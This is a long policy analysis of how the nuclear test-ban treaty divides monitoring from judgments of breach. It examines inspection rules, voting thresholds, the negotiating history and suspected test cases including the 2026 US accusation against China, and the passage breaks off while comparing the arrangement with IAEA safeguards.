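The treaty does not say how strong the evidence must be, so each member can set its own standard. Chalmers and Wingo quote a warning from a 2012 report by the US National Academy of Sciences that the Council may demand so much evidence that it never calls an inspection. Members might insist on proof that only an inspection could provide. That would be a serious loss because, according to Chalmers and Wingo, citing the same report, an inspection would very probably find evidence of a nuclear explosion above about 100 tons.

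### What the inspectors can do and write

The team has at most 40 members, except during drilling, and none of them may come from country A or B. B can propose an observer. A should normally accept, and if it refuses, the inspectors record the refusal in their report. The inspection area may cover up to 1,000 square kilometers and be up to 50 kilometers across.

The inspectors begin with the less intrusive methods. Until the progress report, they can take photographs, measure radiation, collect samples and listen for aftershocks. If the inspection continues, they can also use ground-penetrating radar, magnetic measurements and artificial seismic waves to search for an underground cavity. Drilling into the suspected site for radioactive samples requires a separate vote.

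Country A can protect secrets that have nothing to do with testing by covering equipment and restricting the inspectors' instruments to showing whether a relevant substance is present. It can also declare restricted sites of up to four square kilometers each and 50 square kilometers in total. Together, these sites can cover only 5% of the largest possible inspection area, but the entrance to a test tunnel would take up much less space than that. The inspectors may work right up to the boundary of a restricted site, and A must let some of them in if they show credibly that they cannot do their job from outside. Even then, A negotiates the terms of entry, and the Protocol gives it the final decision on any access. In return, A must make every reasonable effort to show its compliance in some other way.

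The inspectors' report therefore has to describe A's behavior as well as the site. Article IV requires it to cover what the team did, its factual findings, how far A cooperated, and how much access A gave, including any alternatives it offered. Inspectors who disagreed can have their observations attached. The team could write that two soil samples contained radioactive xenon and that A kept the team out of a tunnel for nine days. Article IV does not require the team to say whether A broke the treaty.

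In some cases the facts would leave little to decide. If the inspectors drilled into a cavity under A's hills and brought up fresh fission products, it would be clear that somebody had set off a nuclear explosion there, even if their report didn't say so. But if they found a collapsed mine, faint traces of xenon and a locked door, the Council's members would have to decide what the evidence meant.

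Country A sees the draft report first and has 48 hours to comment. The Director-General must attach its comments and adopt its proposed changes "wherever possible". B has no such right, although the Council receives both countries' assessments of the case. Letting the accused state correct mistakes is fair, but the rule also gives A a chance to soften the wording. Laboratory results are harder to soften, because at least two laboratories must analyze any samples that leave the country, and the results go to every party after A has commented.

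### From the report to a finding

After reviewing the report, the Council must "address any concerns" about whether any non-compliance has occurred and whether B abused its right to request an inspection. The treaty does not say what form a finding of breach should take or how certain the members must be. It also does not oblige the Council to reach a conclusion, since the Council could claim to have addressed the concerns just by discussing the report.

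The treaty sets no special majority for a finding of breach, so the general rule for matters of substance would presumably apply, which requires two-thirds of all members, or 34 votes. Eighteen members could then block a finding, four fewer than it takes to block an inspection. The Council might send inspectors to A with 31 votes, receive a damning report and then fail to make a finding because only 33 members supported it. The question of whether A was in breach would stay open, and each government could still form its own opinion, with much better information than before.

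If the Council deadlocks, a state can turn to the Conference, which also reviews compliance, and can call a special session if a majority of the parties support it. Under the treaty, action against a violator needs two-thirds of all members in the Council but only two-thirds of those "present and voting" in the Conference, although Chalmers and Wingo say that it needs two-thirds of the members in either body. On the usual reading, abstentions do not count as votes. If 150 states attended the Conference and 60 abstained, 60 votes out of the remaining 90 would be enough. If a similar share of the Council abstained (20 of its 51 members), the other 31 could not reach the required 34 votes even if unanimous. The Conference must spend 24 hours trying to reach consensus before it votes. After that, governments nervous about supporting a decision can let it pass by abstaining, which they cannot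 do in the Council.

The Council can also penalize country B if it rejects B's request for an inspection as frivolous or abusive, or ends the inspection for that reason. It can make B pay for the Secretariat's preparations, and it can suspend for a time B's right to request inspections or to sit on the Council. These penalties don't apply when a request simply falls short of 30 votes. Even so, the risk may matter more to a small country with one ambiguous xenon reading than to a great power with a large budget and many allies.

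### What the members can do about a breach

The mildest measure under Article V is a request to fix the problem by a set date. Country A cannot undo an explosion, but it could close the site or invite regular visits. If it ignores the request, it could lose rights, possibly including its vote. The Conference cannot expel A, because Article II protects every party's membership. This makes some sense, since an expelled state would no longer have to admit inspectors.

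The Conference can recommend collective measures only for violations that may damage the purpose of the treaty, and the measures must conform to international law. It cannot order them. If it recommended trade sanctions, each government would decide whether to impose them, as it could have done without the recommendation.

A referral to the United Nations would include "relevant information and conclusions", but the treaty does not specify which UN body should handle it. The Security Council can impose binding sanctions, but each of its five permanent members has nuclear weapons and can veto its decisions. The Council would probably not act on a case against one of them or a close ally.

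Under Article VI, two states can take a dispute over the treaty to the International Court of Justice if both agree. The Conference or the Council can also ask the Court for an advisory opinion on a legal question, with the permission of the UN General Assembly. The Court could then say, for example, whether a very small experiment counts as a "nuclear explosion", a term the treaty does not define. But an advisory opinion is not binding, and the governments would still have to decide what to do about country A.

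## Why did the negotiators leave the judgment to states?

The division between reporting and judging is older than the treaty. When governments began negotiating the test ban in Geneva in January 1994, scientists had already spent more than 17 years working out how countries could share seismic data. They had planned a system that would help governments identify explosions, with no central body to do it for them. The negotiators argued about whether the new data centre should do more than that, and eventually allowed it to do a little more.

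### The scientists' design

The scientists belonged to the Group of Scientific Experts, which met in Geneva from 1976 to 1996 and drew on experts from over 50 countries. Johnson (2009), in *Unfinished Business*, traces the Group to a demand from non-nuclear and non-aligned states, which wanted to answer the claim that nobody could verify a ban on underground tests. Few governments were interested in a test ban at the time, and *Defining a Group of Scientific Experts for Disarmament Verification* (2019) argues that the Group helped keep the idea alive.

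The Group worked by consensus, and its terms of reference did not cover how states would use the data to verify a treaty. Its members still had political disagreements. *Report of the fourth meeting of the Ad Hoc Group* (Basham, 1977), a confidential account for the Canadian government, describes a Soviet delegate who objected to the phrase "national centres". He relented when the others agreed to write of centres "under the complete control of the State within which they are located". The Soviet Union also wanted more than one international centre, including one on its own territory. Several experts replied that the science required only one, and the Dutch delegate said that a political requirement for more was none of the Group's business. The Group still proposed more than one, to achieve "a reliability acceptable to all". Basham could not work out why the Soviets cared so much. They may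 have feared depending on a centre in the West, but this is a guess.

According to Basham, the Group agreed on exchanging data to help states identify seismic events. Elsewhere in the disarmament talks, Sweden had suggested a committee of the treaty's members to discuss suspected violations, and Japan had suggested a "verification committee" that would apparently also analyze the data. Basham asked the Swedish and Japanese experts how these committees would work and got no clear answer. Japan's foreign ministry had apparently not consulted the seismologist who represented Japan in the Group. In 1977, the plan for sharing data was fairly detailed, but how to judge the data had hardly been planned at all.

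The early design of the Group of Scientific Experts also left much of the analysis to the participating countries. Console explains in *The GSE Story* that the Group's 1984 test relied mainly on what it called Level I data. These were measurements that national staff had already read off the recordings, such as the arrival time of a wave. The Group sent them over the World Meteorological Organization's telecommunications network, which already linked countries' weather services.

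The Group's third test began full-scale operation on 1 January 1995, according to Ringdal (1996), during the treaty negotiations. It used a single data centre, in Virginia, and by August it had 37 primary and 75 auxiliary stations. A centre that collects recordings from a whole network can do much more of the analysis itself, so the negotiators now had to decide how much it should do.

### What should the data centre tell governments?

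Much of the evidence on this dispute comes from Rebecca Johnson, who reported on the talks for the Acronym Consortium, a group of four British non-governmental organizations, and later interviewed several of the chief negotiators for her book. She had also coordinated Greenpeace's campaign for a test ban, so she was well informed but not neutral. Her reports and her book should not count as independent confirmation of each other.

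Acronym's *Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* (1995), written during the negotiations, describes a wide range of positions:

- **The United States** wanted the centre only to process, compact and distribute data. States would interpret the data and identify any ambiguous events. It was the only country that had run a prototype of such a centre.
- **A few states**, which the report does not name, wanted the centre to inform them only of suspect events.
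- **Most states** wanted something in between. The Group of 21 (G-21), the non-aligned states in the Conference on Disarmament, pressed for "user friendly" reports with some analysis and a preliminary identification of events.

The G-21's argument was about power as much as convenience, because its members feared that states without their own analysts would have no real part in decisions. In 2008 the IDC recorded about 33 events a day. A foreign ministry with no seismologist could receive the data on all of them and have a legal right to judge each one, but not know which to worry about. If a case reached the Executive Council, the ministry would have to rely on the assessment of a government that had seismologists when it voted, so in practice only a few states would make the judgment.

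This is a good argument for giving governments more analysis, but a weaker one for telling them only about suspect events, because the centre's staff would then decide what deserved attention before any government saw the data. A country with good analysts could still check the recordings, but the countries that most needed help would be unable to notice mistakes.

By October 1995 the positions were converging. States would judge whether an event was a nuclear explosion, and the centre would give them enough analysis to do so. The G-21's broad wording made this easier. In June the group had said that "the Organization" should be able to analyze all the data and be responsible for doing so. As Acronym points out, the Organization includes the member states' own political bodies as well as the staff, so the demand did not necessarily conflict with the American position.

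In her book, Johnson describes the G-21 as asking the IDC at least to identify events that were clearly natural. Event screening looks like the practical result, since the IDC does something close to this when it screens out a deep earthquake. It does not label any event as a nuclear test in its standard products. The negotiators thus let the IDC's staff make identifications that accuse nobody and left the rest to governments.

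The negotiators fought much harder over seats on the Executive Council than over the powers of the Technical Secretariat. Acronym's *A Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* (1997) found little controversy over the Secretariat's powers. The five recognized nuclear powers wanted guaranteed seats on the Council. Japan and the G-21 rejected permanent seats, and Japan at one point proposed having no Council. One plan would have favored countries with large nuclear industries, which some non-nuclear states compared to putting foxes in charge of the henhouse. The greater concern over the Council makes sense if governments expected it to make the decisions that could hurt them.

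### Secret evidence and the vote on inspections

Two other disputes affected who could judge. One was over national technical means, such as spy satellites. The United States, Russia and most European states wanted governments to be able to use evidence from these sources to request an inspection. They argued that a cheating state could calculate its chances of evading a known monitoring network, but not if it also had to evade unknown satellites.

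China and Pakistan wanted to exclude this evidence because only a few countries could collect it. Pakistan's foreign minister said it could be "subjective, selective and unreliable", though Pakistan accepted that an accused state might use it to defend itself. China proposed that the treaty's network have its own satellites, which would have given every state the same pictures, but most states did not want to pay for the satellites.

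France suggested admitting national evidence but giving it less weight than the network's data. South Africa went further and proposed that the treaty organization take an "objective" role in evaluating national evidence. The United States rejected these compromises and called the issue a "treaty breaker". According to the 1997 Acronym report, the Clinton administration had heard that the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies would otherwise refuse to certify to the Senate that the treaty was verifiable. The final text admits national evidence only if it is consistent with international law, a condition Russia interpreted as ruling out espionage.

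This outcome made a judgment by the staff harder to defend. Suppose the staff in Vienna had concluded from the network's data that a tremor was probably an earthquake, while the United States had photographs of a test being prepared. The staff would have judged with less information than one of the parties had. If the staff expressed no view, the United States could avoid having its evidence contradicted in this way. Johnson does not report that American negotiators made this argument, but it fits their positions on the data centre and national evidence.

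The other dispute was over whether an inspection's supporters or its opponents would have to assemble the votes. A "red light" rule lets an inspection go ahead unless the Council votes to stop it, while a "green light" rule requires the Council to approve it first.

| Who proposed it | Rule for starting an inspection |
|---|---|
| United States (its first preference) | Goes ahead unless a majority of the Council votes against it |
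| Iran | Request must rest on the network's data; goes ahead unless three-quarters vote against it |
| Australia, for requests based on the network's data | Goes ahead unless two-thirds vote against it |
| Australia, for requests based only on national evidence | Two-thirds must vote in favor |
| China, India, Pakistan, Russia, Israel and some of the G-21 | Two-thirds or three-quarters must vote in favor |
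| Jaap Ramaker of the Netherlands, the committee's chair, in his drafts of May and June 1996 | A majority must vote in favor |

Iran and Australia would also have required a two-thirds vote in favor before a second, more intrusive phase. The United States worried that politicking would give a violator time to destroy evidence, while its opponents feared harassment and spying at their military sites. The United States could "live with" Ramaker's simple majority of 26 votes, but China insisted that an inspection was a matter of substance, which implied a two-thirds majority of 34. In August, China told the Americans that it could not sign. The two countries settled on 30 votes, midway between the two thresholds. Ramaker presented this as a procedural change, though Acronym calls it the only substantive amendment to his June text.

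Distrust of international officials alone does not explain the American position. The United States did not want the staff to say what an event was, but it would have let them send inspectors unless a majority of governments objected. China praised the network's data as "relatively objective and just" but insisted that governments vote before anyone acted on it. Both countries accepted an international staff for some purposes, but they wanted to limit it at different points.

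### Which reasons explain the division?

*Sovereignty* is the explanation with the longest documented history, from the Soviet wording of 1977 to the fears about inspections in 1996. It explains why states would not accept a binding verdict from the staff. If the United States believed that a rival was testing, it would not let officials in Vienna decide whether it could act on that belief. But a staff opinion need not bind anyone. A government could read "probably a nuclear explosion", disagree and carry on as before. Sovereignty therefore explains the word "final" in paragraph 18 better than it explains why the staff give no opinion on causes.

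The evidence for *distrust of an international staff* is weaker. The Soviet demand for a second centre suggests it, as does the United States' reliance mainly on its own seismic stations, which Basham noted in 1977. But governments had recently accepted a more active staff under the 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention. Chalmers and Wingo point out that its secretariat must tell the treaty's council about doubts over compliance.

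*Protecting the staff from political pressure* is the motive most directly tied to the dispute over the data centre. In 1995 Acronym wrote that the chief aim of the American position was to spare the data centre the risk and responsibility of judging events. That is an observer's reading from the time, and a rather generous one, since the arrangement also suited the country with the best intelligence. But the danger was real, because the states that host the monitoring stations own and operate them, and a data centre that accused a host state of testing might lose that state's data. Under the arrangement, governments can still lobby over the screening rules, but officials don't have to put the network at risk by announcing that a state has tested.

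Scientific uncertainty, often cited in later defenses of the division, justifies caution about naming a cause from seismic data alone, but it doesn't fully explain why negotiators left the judgment to states. Chalmers and Wingo quote a British argument, published in 2011, that no known remote method can show unambiguously that an underground event was a nuclear explosion. Negotiators knew of the problem. In August 1995 Ola Dahlman, the Swedish chairman of the Group of Scientific Experts, told them that methods for characterizing events needed more work. But governments face the same uncertainty, and most have fewer experts. Officials could also have reported how confident they were, as weather forecasters do. Nor does uncertainty explain why the Council would still make the finding after inspectors had drilled and found clear proof.

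Cost mattered to the negotiators and came up in their arguments over satellites, gas detectors and whether to give the work to the International Atomic Energy Agency. But Johnson's accounts do not present it as a reason for leaving the judgment to states. It would be an odd reason, because analyzing an event once in Vienna costs less than analyzing it in a hundred capitals. Leaving the work to states might save the organization money, but only by moving the expense to governments, including the poor ones that had asked for help.

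In *Information Systems in Treaty Regimes* (2002), the political scientist Xinyuan Dai offers a more general explanation. Dai argues that how a treaty gathers information depends on whether the victims of violations can easily detect them and whether the victims' governments share their interests. An exporter notices a new tariff when customs officers collect it. Detecting a small underground explosion on another continent requires instruments, so states have reason to share them.

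Nearly every government that wants the ban to hold gains from a reliable recording, and one country can use it without leaving less for the others. But a finding of breach helps some governments and hurts others. It may force an ally to choose sides or a trading partner to consider sanctions, so we would expect states to share data more readily than the power to judge a breach. States were similarly cautious about the article on enforcement. Earlier drafts named the UN General Assembly and the Security Council as places to take a serious case, but the final text names only "the United Nations", because several states worried about bias and the permanent members' vetoes.

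According to the political scientist Nancy Gallagher, whose work Johnson summarizes, American supporters of arms control disagree about what verification is for. Some see it mainly as a way to deter cheating and build confidence, while others want the highest possible level of detection and proof. For deterrence, it may be enough that a cheat expects many governments to see the evidence, whether or not an official in Vienna ever announces what it means. That works less well for a government that cannot interpret the evidence, which is why the G-21 kept asking for more than data.

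## What happened when a nuclear test was suspected?

North Korea is the only country that has openly tested nuclear weapons in this century. It declared six tests between 2006 and 2017, and the network detected all of them, as Robert Floyd noted in a CTBTO (2026) statement. Each time, the data, the CTBTO's public comments and the governments' conclusions agreed. These cases were easy because the seismic waves were strong, with magnitudes rising from about 4 in 2006 to about 6 in 2017, and because North Korea announced every test.

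The CTBTO's officials still chose their words carefully. In 2013 Tibor Tóth, then its head, described North Korea's third test as an event with explosion-like characteristics. After the fourth, in January 2016, his successor Lassina Zerbo spoke of an unusual seismic event. They could leave it to North Korea to announce that the tests were nuclear, which the monitoring data could not always establish. After the 2009 test, the network's radionuclide stations found no trace of it, so the shared data pointed to an explosion without proving that it was nuclear.

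No government had to establish a breach of the treaty, because North Korea never signed it. The UN Security Council imposed or tightened sanctions after every test. Governments can evidently act on shared data when nobody disputes what happened, but these cases are little guide to what would happen if a suspected state denied testing.

### Novaya Zemlya and Nyonoksa

On 16 August 1997, seismic stations recorded an event of about magnitude 3.5 near Novaya Zemlya, the Arctic islands where Russia has its nuclear test site. American officials had noticed activity at the site and suspected a test. The treaty had been open for signature for less than a year, and the network was only partly built.

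Seismologists inside and outside government studied the recordings and placed the event under the Kara Sea, more than 100 kilometers from the test site. Norwegian seismologists also found a smaller event that had occurred in roughly the same place about four hours after the first and looked like an aftershock. In November, after a review by outside experts, the CIA announced that the event had not been nuclear and was unrelated to the activity at the site.

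This is the clearest example of an accuser being corrected by shared recordings. It helped that the location was almost enough to clear Russia, so the experts did not have to rely on telling a small earthquake from a small explosion. It also helped that the Clinton administration had signed the treaty and wanted the Senate to approve it. The recordings gave American officials a good reason to drop the accusation, but nobody could have forced them to.

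On 8 August 2019, an explosion at Nyonoksa, a naval test range on the White Sea, killed at least five employees of Rosatom, Russia's state nuclear company. Radiation rose briefly in a nearby city. The network's seismic and infrasound stations detected the blast, but over the next few days several radionuclide stations in Russia stopped sending data to Vienna. Zerbo disclosed the gap and said the operators had reported communication problems. A Russian deputy foreign minister replied that the accident was no business of the CTBTO and that sending data was voluntary, as it is until the treaty enters into force. The stations later resumed sending data.

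In October 2019 Thomas DiNanno, a State Department official, told a UN committee that a nuclear reaction had caused the explosion, which happened while Russia was recovering a nuclear-powered cruise missile. He did not call it a weapons test. The explosion was therefore never a strong test-ban case, but the gap in the data matters for any network whose members run their own stations. Other governments could see that the stations had stopped sending data, which made them more suspicious, but they could not tell whether the equipment had failed or the operators had been ordered to stop.

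### The accusation against China

DiNanno, by then an undersecretary of state, raised the subject of secret explosions again on 6 February 2026, the day after the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals expired. He told the Conference on Disarmament that China had carried out nuclear explosive tests, including one on 22 June 2020, and had prepared for others with planned yields in the hundreds of tons.

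*U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (Liang, 2026) reports that this was the first time the United States had directly accused China of violating its obligations under the treaty. Previously, it had reported only "concerns". Because China has signed but not ratified the treaty, its obligation is the general duty not to undermine the treaty's purpose.

DiNanno said that China had hidden its tests by *decoupling*, which means setting off the device in a large underground cavity. Much of the energy then goes into raising the pressure of the gas in the cavity, and less reaches the rock as seismic waves. The United States and the Soviet Union both tried this during the Cold War, so the method is real, but it makes the accusation hard to check. A weak signal could come from a hidden nuclear test, a small earthquake or a few tons of ordinary explosive.

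Eleven days later Christopher Yeaw, an assistant secretary of state, gave the details in a talk (Hudson Institute, *Assistant Secretary of State Christopher Yeaw on the End of the New START Treaty*, 2026). The network's station PS23, at Makanchi in Kazakhstan, had recorded a magnitude 2.75 event at 9:18 GMT. Yeaw saw "very little possibility" that it was anything but a single explosion. He thought it did not fit an earthquake or a mining blast, in which engineers fire many charges in quick succession.

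China's foreign ministry called the accusation groundless and said that the United States was inventing a pretext to resume testing. President Trump had announced in October 2025 that the United States would do so. A spokesperson for China's embassy in Washington called the accusation "political manipulation", according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Reveals New Details of Alleged Chinese Nuclear Test*.

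### Two statements from Vienna

Floyd commented on the accusation twice, both times in reply to journalists. The CTBTO published his first statement on the day of DiNanno's speech and his second (CTBTO, 2026) on the day of Yeaw's talk.

| | 6 February 2026 | 17 February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What American officials had made public | The date, and planned yields in the hundreds of tons | The minute, the station and the magnitude |
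| What Floyd said the network had recorded | No event "consistent with the characteristics of a nuclear weapon test explosion" | "Two very small seismic events", 12 seconds apart |
| What he said it could do at about 500 tons and above | Detect nuclear test explosions | Identify events consistent with them |
| What he said about the cause | More detailed analyses had "not altered that determination" | "With this data alone", nobody could assess it with confidence |

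The two statements can both be true. Ben Dando of NORSAR, the Norwegian foundation for seismology, told NPR (*U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test*, 2026) that only one station had recorded the signal. In practice, the reviewed bulletin requires three stations, so the signal would not have counted as an event.

Kitov found only one event in the reviewed bulletin for a large area around the test site between 21 and 23 June 2020. It had a magnitude of 3.87 and happened at 10:38 GMT, 80 minutes after the time Yeaw gave. Even if the 9:18 signal had been in the bulletin, it would have been too small for the IDC's screening tests.

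Read strictly, Floyd's statement of 6 February meant that the IDC had found nothing that met its criteria. It also gave the network's detection limit of 500 tons, so a careful reader could have worked out that a smaller test remained possible. But "no event consistent with" a nuclear test sounds like a finding that no test took place, and at least some specialists took it as support for that conclusion. In *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China's Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur*, Rodgers and Bermudez of the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington reported finding no seismic event at the site in several public databases, and quoted Floyd's first statement "to further confirm this point".

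Whether "consistent with" is already a judgment depends on how it is used. If it means only that a recording met or failed a published criterion, it is close to what the IDC reports every day. Floyd went further on 6 February. He had been asked about explosions that might be too small for the network to identify, and by calling the result a "determination", he made it sound like an answer to the question that paragraph 18 leaves to states. He may have had little choice, since a refusal to comment would have looked like support for the accusation.

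The second statement is a better model. In it, Floyd gave the times and coordinates of what the network had recorded and explained why the staff could not name a cause. The statement also corrected a common misunderstanding about the 500-ton figure by changing "detecting" to "identifying". The network can detect much smaller events, as it did with these two, but it cannot reliably identify them, at least with its usual methods.

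The staff may not have looked closely at the Makanchi signal until Yeaw gave its exact time, though Floyd did not say so. If so, the monitors learned where to look from the accuser. Floyd then gave everyone else a fuller account than Yeaw had, reporting two events rather than a single explosion.

Yeaw complained that the CTBTO had responded to Trump's October 2025 announcement by declaring that its network could detect any test anywhere, and had admitted to limits only after DiNanno's speech. He suggested that Floyd and his staff should reconsider how they balance promoting the treaty against detecting tests. His government was defending its own accusation, but the conflict of interest is real. The CTBTO's staff run the network and also campaign for the treaty's entry into force. Floyd used both February statements to point out that the treaty's other tools will not be available until it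 enters into force, and people will read his wording with that campaign in mind.

### What can one weak signal show?

Explosions mostly produce *compressional waves*, in which the ground moves back and forth along the wave's path. Earthquakes produce more *shear waves*, in which the ground moves across the path. When an event is too small for the surface-wave comparison in the IDC's screening, seismologists can compare these two wave types instead.

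NORSAR found strong compressional waves, as an explosion would produce. But it warned that earthquakes can look the same, especially from a single station, and that it could not determine the location precisely. In a press release of 19 February, quoted by Liang, it concluded that it "cannot confirm or refute" the accusation. NORSAR thus agreed with Yeaw about the main feature of the signal, but not about how much it proved.

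The second event makes the signal harder to interpret. In *China's Secret Nuclear Tests*, published in August 2026 by the German foreign-policy institute SWP, Philipp Rombach treats the 12-second gap between the two events as a further sign of a hidden test. An explosion in a cavity can make the cavity collapse a little later, which would produce a second signal. But both signals should then come from the same place, and Floyd's coordinates for the two events are about 59 kilometers apart.

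That does not rule out a collapse, because the coordinates may be badly wrong. Makanchi is about 720 kilometers from the test site, so a five-degree error in the measured direction of a wave would move the location by 63 kilometers. But if the coordinates are that rough, they also can't confirm Rombach's statement that the event took place beneath the test site.

Even if the event was an explosion, it may not have been nuclear. Christopher Wright, an independent nuclear analyst, said in Science's *Allegations of a Chinese nuclear blast may reignite weapons testing* (2026) that a few tons of chemical explosive could have caused it. He saw nothing in the published evidence that could only have come from an explosion, a nuclear blast or even the Chinese test site.

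Kitov's search for similar waveforms shows how common small events are in the region. The automated search found 30 in three days, 12 of them on 22 June, though no analyst has confirmed the detections. Twenty of the 30 fell between 6:00 and 15:00, which suggested to him that most came from mining and other industry. Kitov did not have the exact time of the alleged test, and he did not single out the 9:18 signal or give it a cause. His study makes a small tremor there less remarkable, but it does not rebut Yeaw's argument that this one looked different from a mining blast.

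The estimates of size depend on how the explosion took place, if it was one. Yeaw put it at 10 tons for a nuclear device set off directly in hard rock, with no cavity, according to Ford (2026), in *US Claims of Secret Nuclear Testing & Implications*. Dando's figure was "perhaps tens of tons". To allow for a cavity, one multiplies by a *decoupling factor*:

true yield ≈ apparent yield × decoupling factor

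| Where the device exploded | Decoupling factor | True yield if it looked like 10 tons |
|---|---|---|
| Directly in hard rock, no cavity | 1 | 10 tons |
| A long cavity like a tunnel | 5 to 10 | 50 to 100 tons |
| A large cavity in hard rock | 20 to 40 | 200 to 400 tons |
| A large cavity in salt (the most effective on record) | 70 | 700 tons |

The factor for a tunnel comes from Kitov, who cites experiments with chemical explosives. The other factors come from a 2012 report by the US National Academy of Sciences that Liang summarizes. The kind of ground is also in dispute. Rodgers and Bermudez consider Lop Nur well suited to decoupling because it lies in a salt lake, while Liang points out that China held its earlier tests there in granite and other rock. The same recording could therefore come from an explosion of anywhere between 10 and 700 tons. Because the top of that range is above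 500 tons, the yield at which the network is supposed to identify tests anywhere, that threshold makes sense only for explosions that nobody has tried to hide.

The SWP paper uses the estimate of 200 to 400 tons, which assumes a cavity in rock, and argues that so large a yield strongly suggests a nuclear explosion because permitted experiments with chemical explosives are smaller. This argument is circular, because the yield is that large only if the explosion was decoupled, and the reason for believing it was decoupled is that it was a secret nuclear test. Without that assumption, the recording is compatible with 5 tons of conventional explosive, by Yeaw's own estimate. Rombach himself calls the evidence inconclusive overall.

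A cavity big enough for such a test should leave other traces. Kitov gives a cavity radius of about 20 meters for a 1,000-ton explosion, which means removing about 33,500 cubic meters of rock. In hard rock, radioactive material can also escape through cracks. Floyd mentioned no such material in either statement. Rodgers and Bermudez compared satellite images of the northern tunnel area from 26 March 2020 and 25 June 2020, three days after the alleged test, and saw no significant change. But Lop Nur is large, the tunnel might have been dug earlier, and a deep explosion might not mark the surface, so they call the comparison inconclusive too.

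A larger event can be easier to identify because its signal is stronger. On 27 February 2022, stations recorded a magnitude 4.8 tremor near the same site. *The 27 February 2022 Lop Nor earthquake* (Gibbons, Chaves and Fisk, 2022) compared its waves with those of past earthquakes and nuclear tests in the area, and found that they looked more like the earthquakes'. If the two magnitudes are on comparable scales, the tremor's waves were more than 100 times as large as those of the disputed event. Seismologists could study them from stations as far away as Alaska.

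The same kind of comparison could lower the detection threshold at known test sites. Liang cites a 2020 report in which two experts at Lawrence Livermore, an American weapons laboratory, estimated that the network may be able to use recordings of past explosions to detect new ones of a few tons or less. But Kitov explains that for nearby stations, the new event must be within several kilometers of the old one. A government could therefore avoid the comparison by digging its new tunnel farther away.

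### Evidence that only one state has

Yeaw said that he had looked at "additional data", but he declined to answer when NPR asked whether the United States had anything beyond the public seismic readings. According to Science's article, the United States might have pictures of a containment vessel before its installation, intercepted conversations between Chinese weapons scientists, or radioactive traces collected by an American aircraft. Any of these could prove more than the Makanchi recording, but American officials have not revealed whether any such evidence exists.

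Christopher Ford, who held DiNanno's post in the first Trump administration, finds the accusation "highly credible" and is sure that it rests on more than seismic data. He points out that DiNanno spoke of tests in the plural, and of preparations for tests of a particular size. No seismometer could have recorded those preparations. A State Department report drafted before 22 June 2020 had already raised concerns about Lop Nur and referred to further information in a classified annex.

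Ford's argument shows that the American case probably rests on secret intelligence, but not that the intelligence is right. He is also not a detached judge. He worked on the earlier reports with DiNanno, once had Yeaw on his staff, and has argued for years that the United States should allow itself small nuclear tests. Given the long history of suspicion, American analysts may have been watching Lop Nur closely. That would have made them more likely to notice a real test, but also more likely to see one in an ambiguous signal. In 1997 officials also connected a tremor with activity at a test site, and the recordings were good enough to show that the two were unrelated. This time the recordings are not good enough to tell whether the tremor and the activity were connected.

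Other governments have had to decide how far to trust an assessment they cannot check. *Alleged Violation of Nuclear Tests Moratorium by China* (2026), published by the Polish institute PISM on 17 February, reported that no other government or intelligence service had confirmed the accusation. In August Rombach still knew of no conclusive independent check on the American estimate of the yield. He urged Germany and the rest of Europe to make their own assessment. That would be a sensible use of the right to judge that paragraph 18 gives every state, but European experts would have the same weak signal to work with unless the United States shared secret information or their own intelligence services had some.

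China could probably do more than anyone to settle the matter. The geophysicist Paul Richards told Science that Chinese seismologists surely have recordings from their own dense network, which is largely closed to foreigners, and that the world should encourage China to release the relevant ones. With data from a dozen nearby stations, analysts could fix the location and compare the waves from several directions. But according to Ford, the State Department complained in its 2020 report that China had frequently blocked data from its IMS stations, as Russia may have done after Nyonoksa. China and Russia also declined the Biden administration's invitation to observe activities at the American test site in Nevada, according to SWP.

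Rombach concludes that if China keeps refusing to explain itself, there will be "strong grounds" for believing that it tested. That conclusion is too strong, because China is secretive about its whole nuclear program and would probably keep its recordings closed whether or not it had tested. Its silence is a good reason to ask for more information, but it is weak evidence of a test. Otherwise, any government could accuse a secretive rival on thin evidence and treat the lack of an answer as proof.

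The shared data did not lead the United States to withdraw or soften its claim, but they let other people check part of it instead of taking it all on trust. Because Yeaw named a network station and a minute, NORSAR could publish its own reading of the signal two days later, which showed that the public part of the evidence was weaker than he had made it sound. If he had cited only secret intelligence, outsiders would have had nothing to examine. The network is therefore still useful below its threshold for checking what governments say about its data, though not for finding out what happened.

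Governments would need an inspection for that, and even if the treaty were in force, inspectors would struggle to investigate an event from 2020. Daryl Kimball, who heads the Arms Control Association, an American group that supports the treaty, has proposed voluntary measures instead. In the association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026), he recalls a 2023 suggestion by Jill Hruby, who then ran the US nuclear weapons agency. The United States, Russia and China would bring radiation detectors to one another's *subcritical* experiments, which involve nuclear material but no self-sustaining chain reaction, and confirm that they were permitted. This could reduce suspicion about the experiments that each country declares, but not about any conducted in a secret tunnel.

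The accusation was still unresolved when Kimball spoke in September 2026. The United States had taken no steps that year to resume nuclear explosions, though he believed the White House was still exploring its options. On 30 September, the United States set off chemical explosives underground to improve the detection of low-yield nuclear tests, The Straits Times reported in *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear blast* (2026). According to Trevithick's *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (2026), the explosion took place in a tunnel and imitated a decoupled test of the kind China is accused of conducting.

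American seismologists may learn enough from such experiments to reexamine the Makanchi recording and draw a firmer conclusion. Other governments could check that conclusion if the United States published the experiments' results. Without those results, they would have the same recording but not know how to interpret it.

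## How do other arms control treaties divide reporting from judging?

The governments that disagree about Lop Nur have no official interpretation of the evidence to accept or reject. Other treaties divide reporting and judging differently. Nuclear inspectors draw conclusions about whole countries from data that other governments never see. Officials who monitor the ban on chemical weapons have named the air force responsible for several gas attacks. The ban on biological weapons has no monitoring body. All three systems are in force, so their members have had to deal with real accusations.

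### Secret data at the IAEA

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states do not turn civilian nuclear material into weapons. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), members without nuclear weapons must accept *safeguards*. These states declare their nuclear material and facilities, and inspectors measure the material, seal containers, review camera footage and swab surfaces for traces of uranium.

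The agency's secretariat (its staff) then judges whether the declarations are correct and complete. If a state has also accepted an Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors wider access, the secretariat can draw what UNIDIR (2020), the UN's disarmament research institute, calls the "broader conclusion" that all the state's nuclear material is in peaceful use. The IDC does not draw such conclusions, even about a single tremor.

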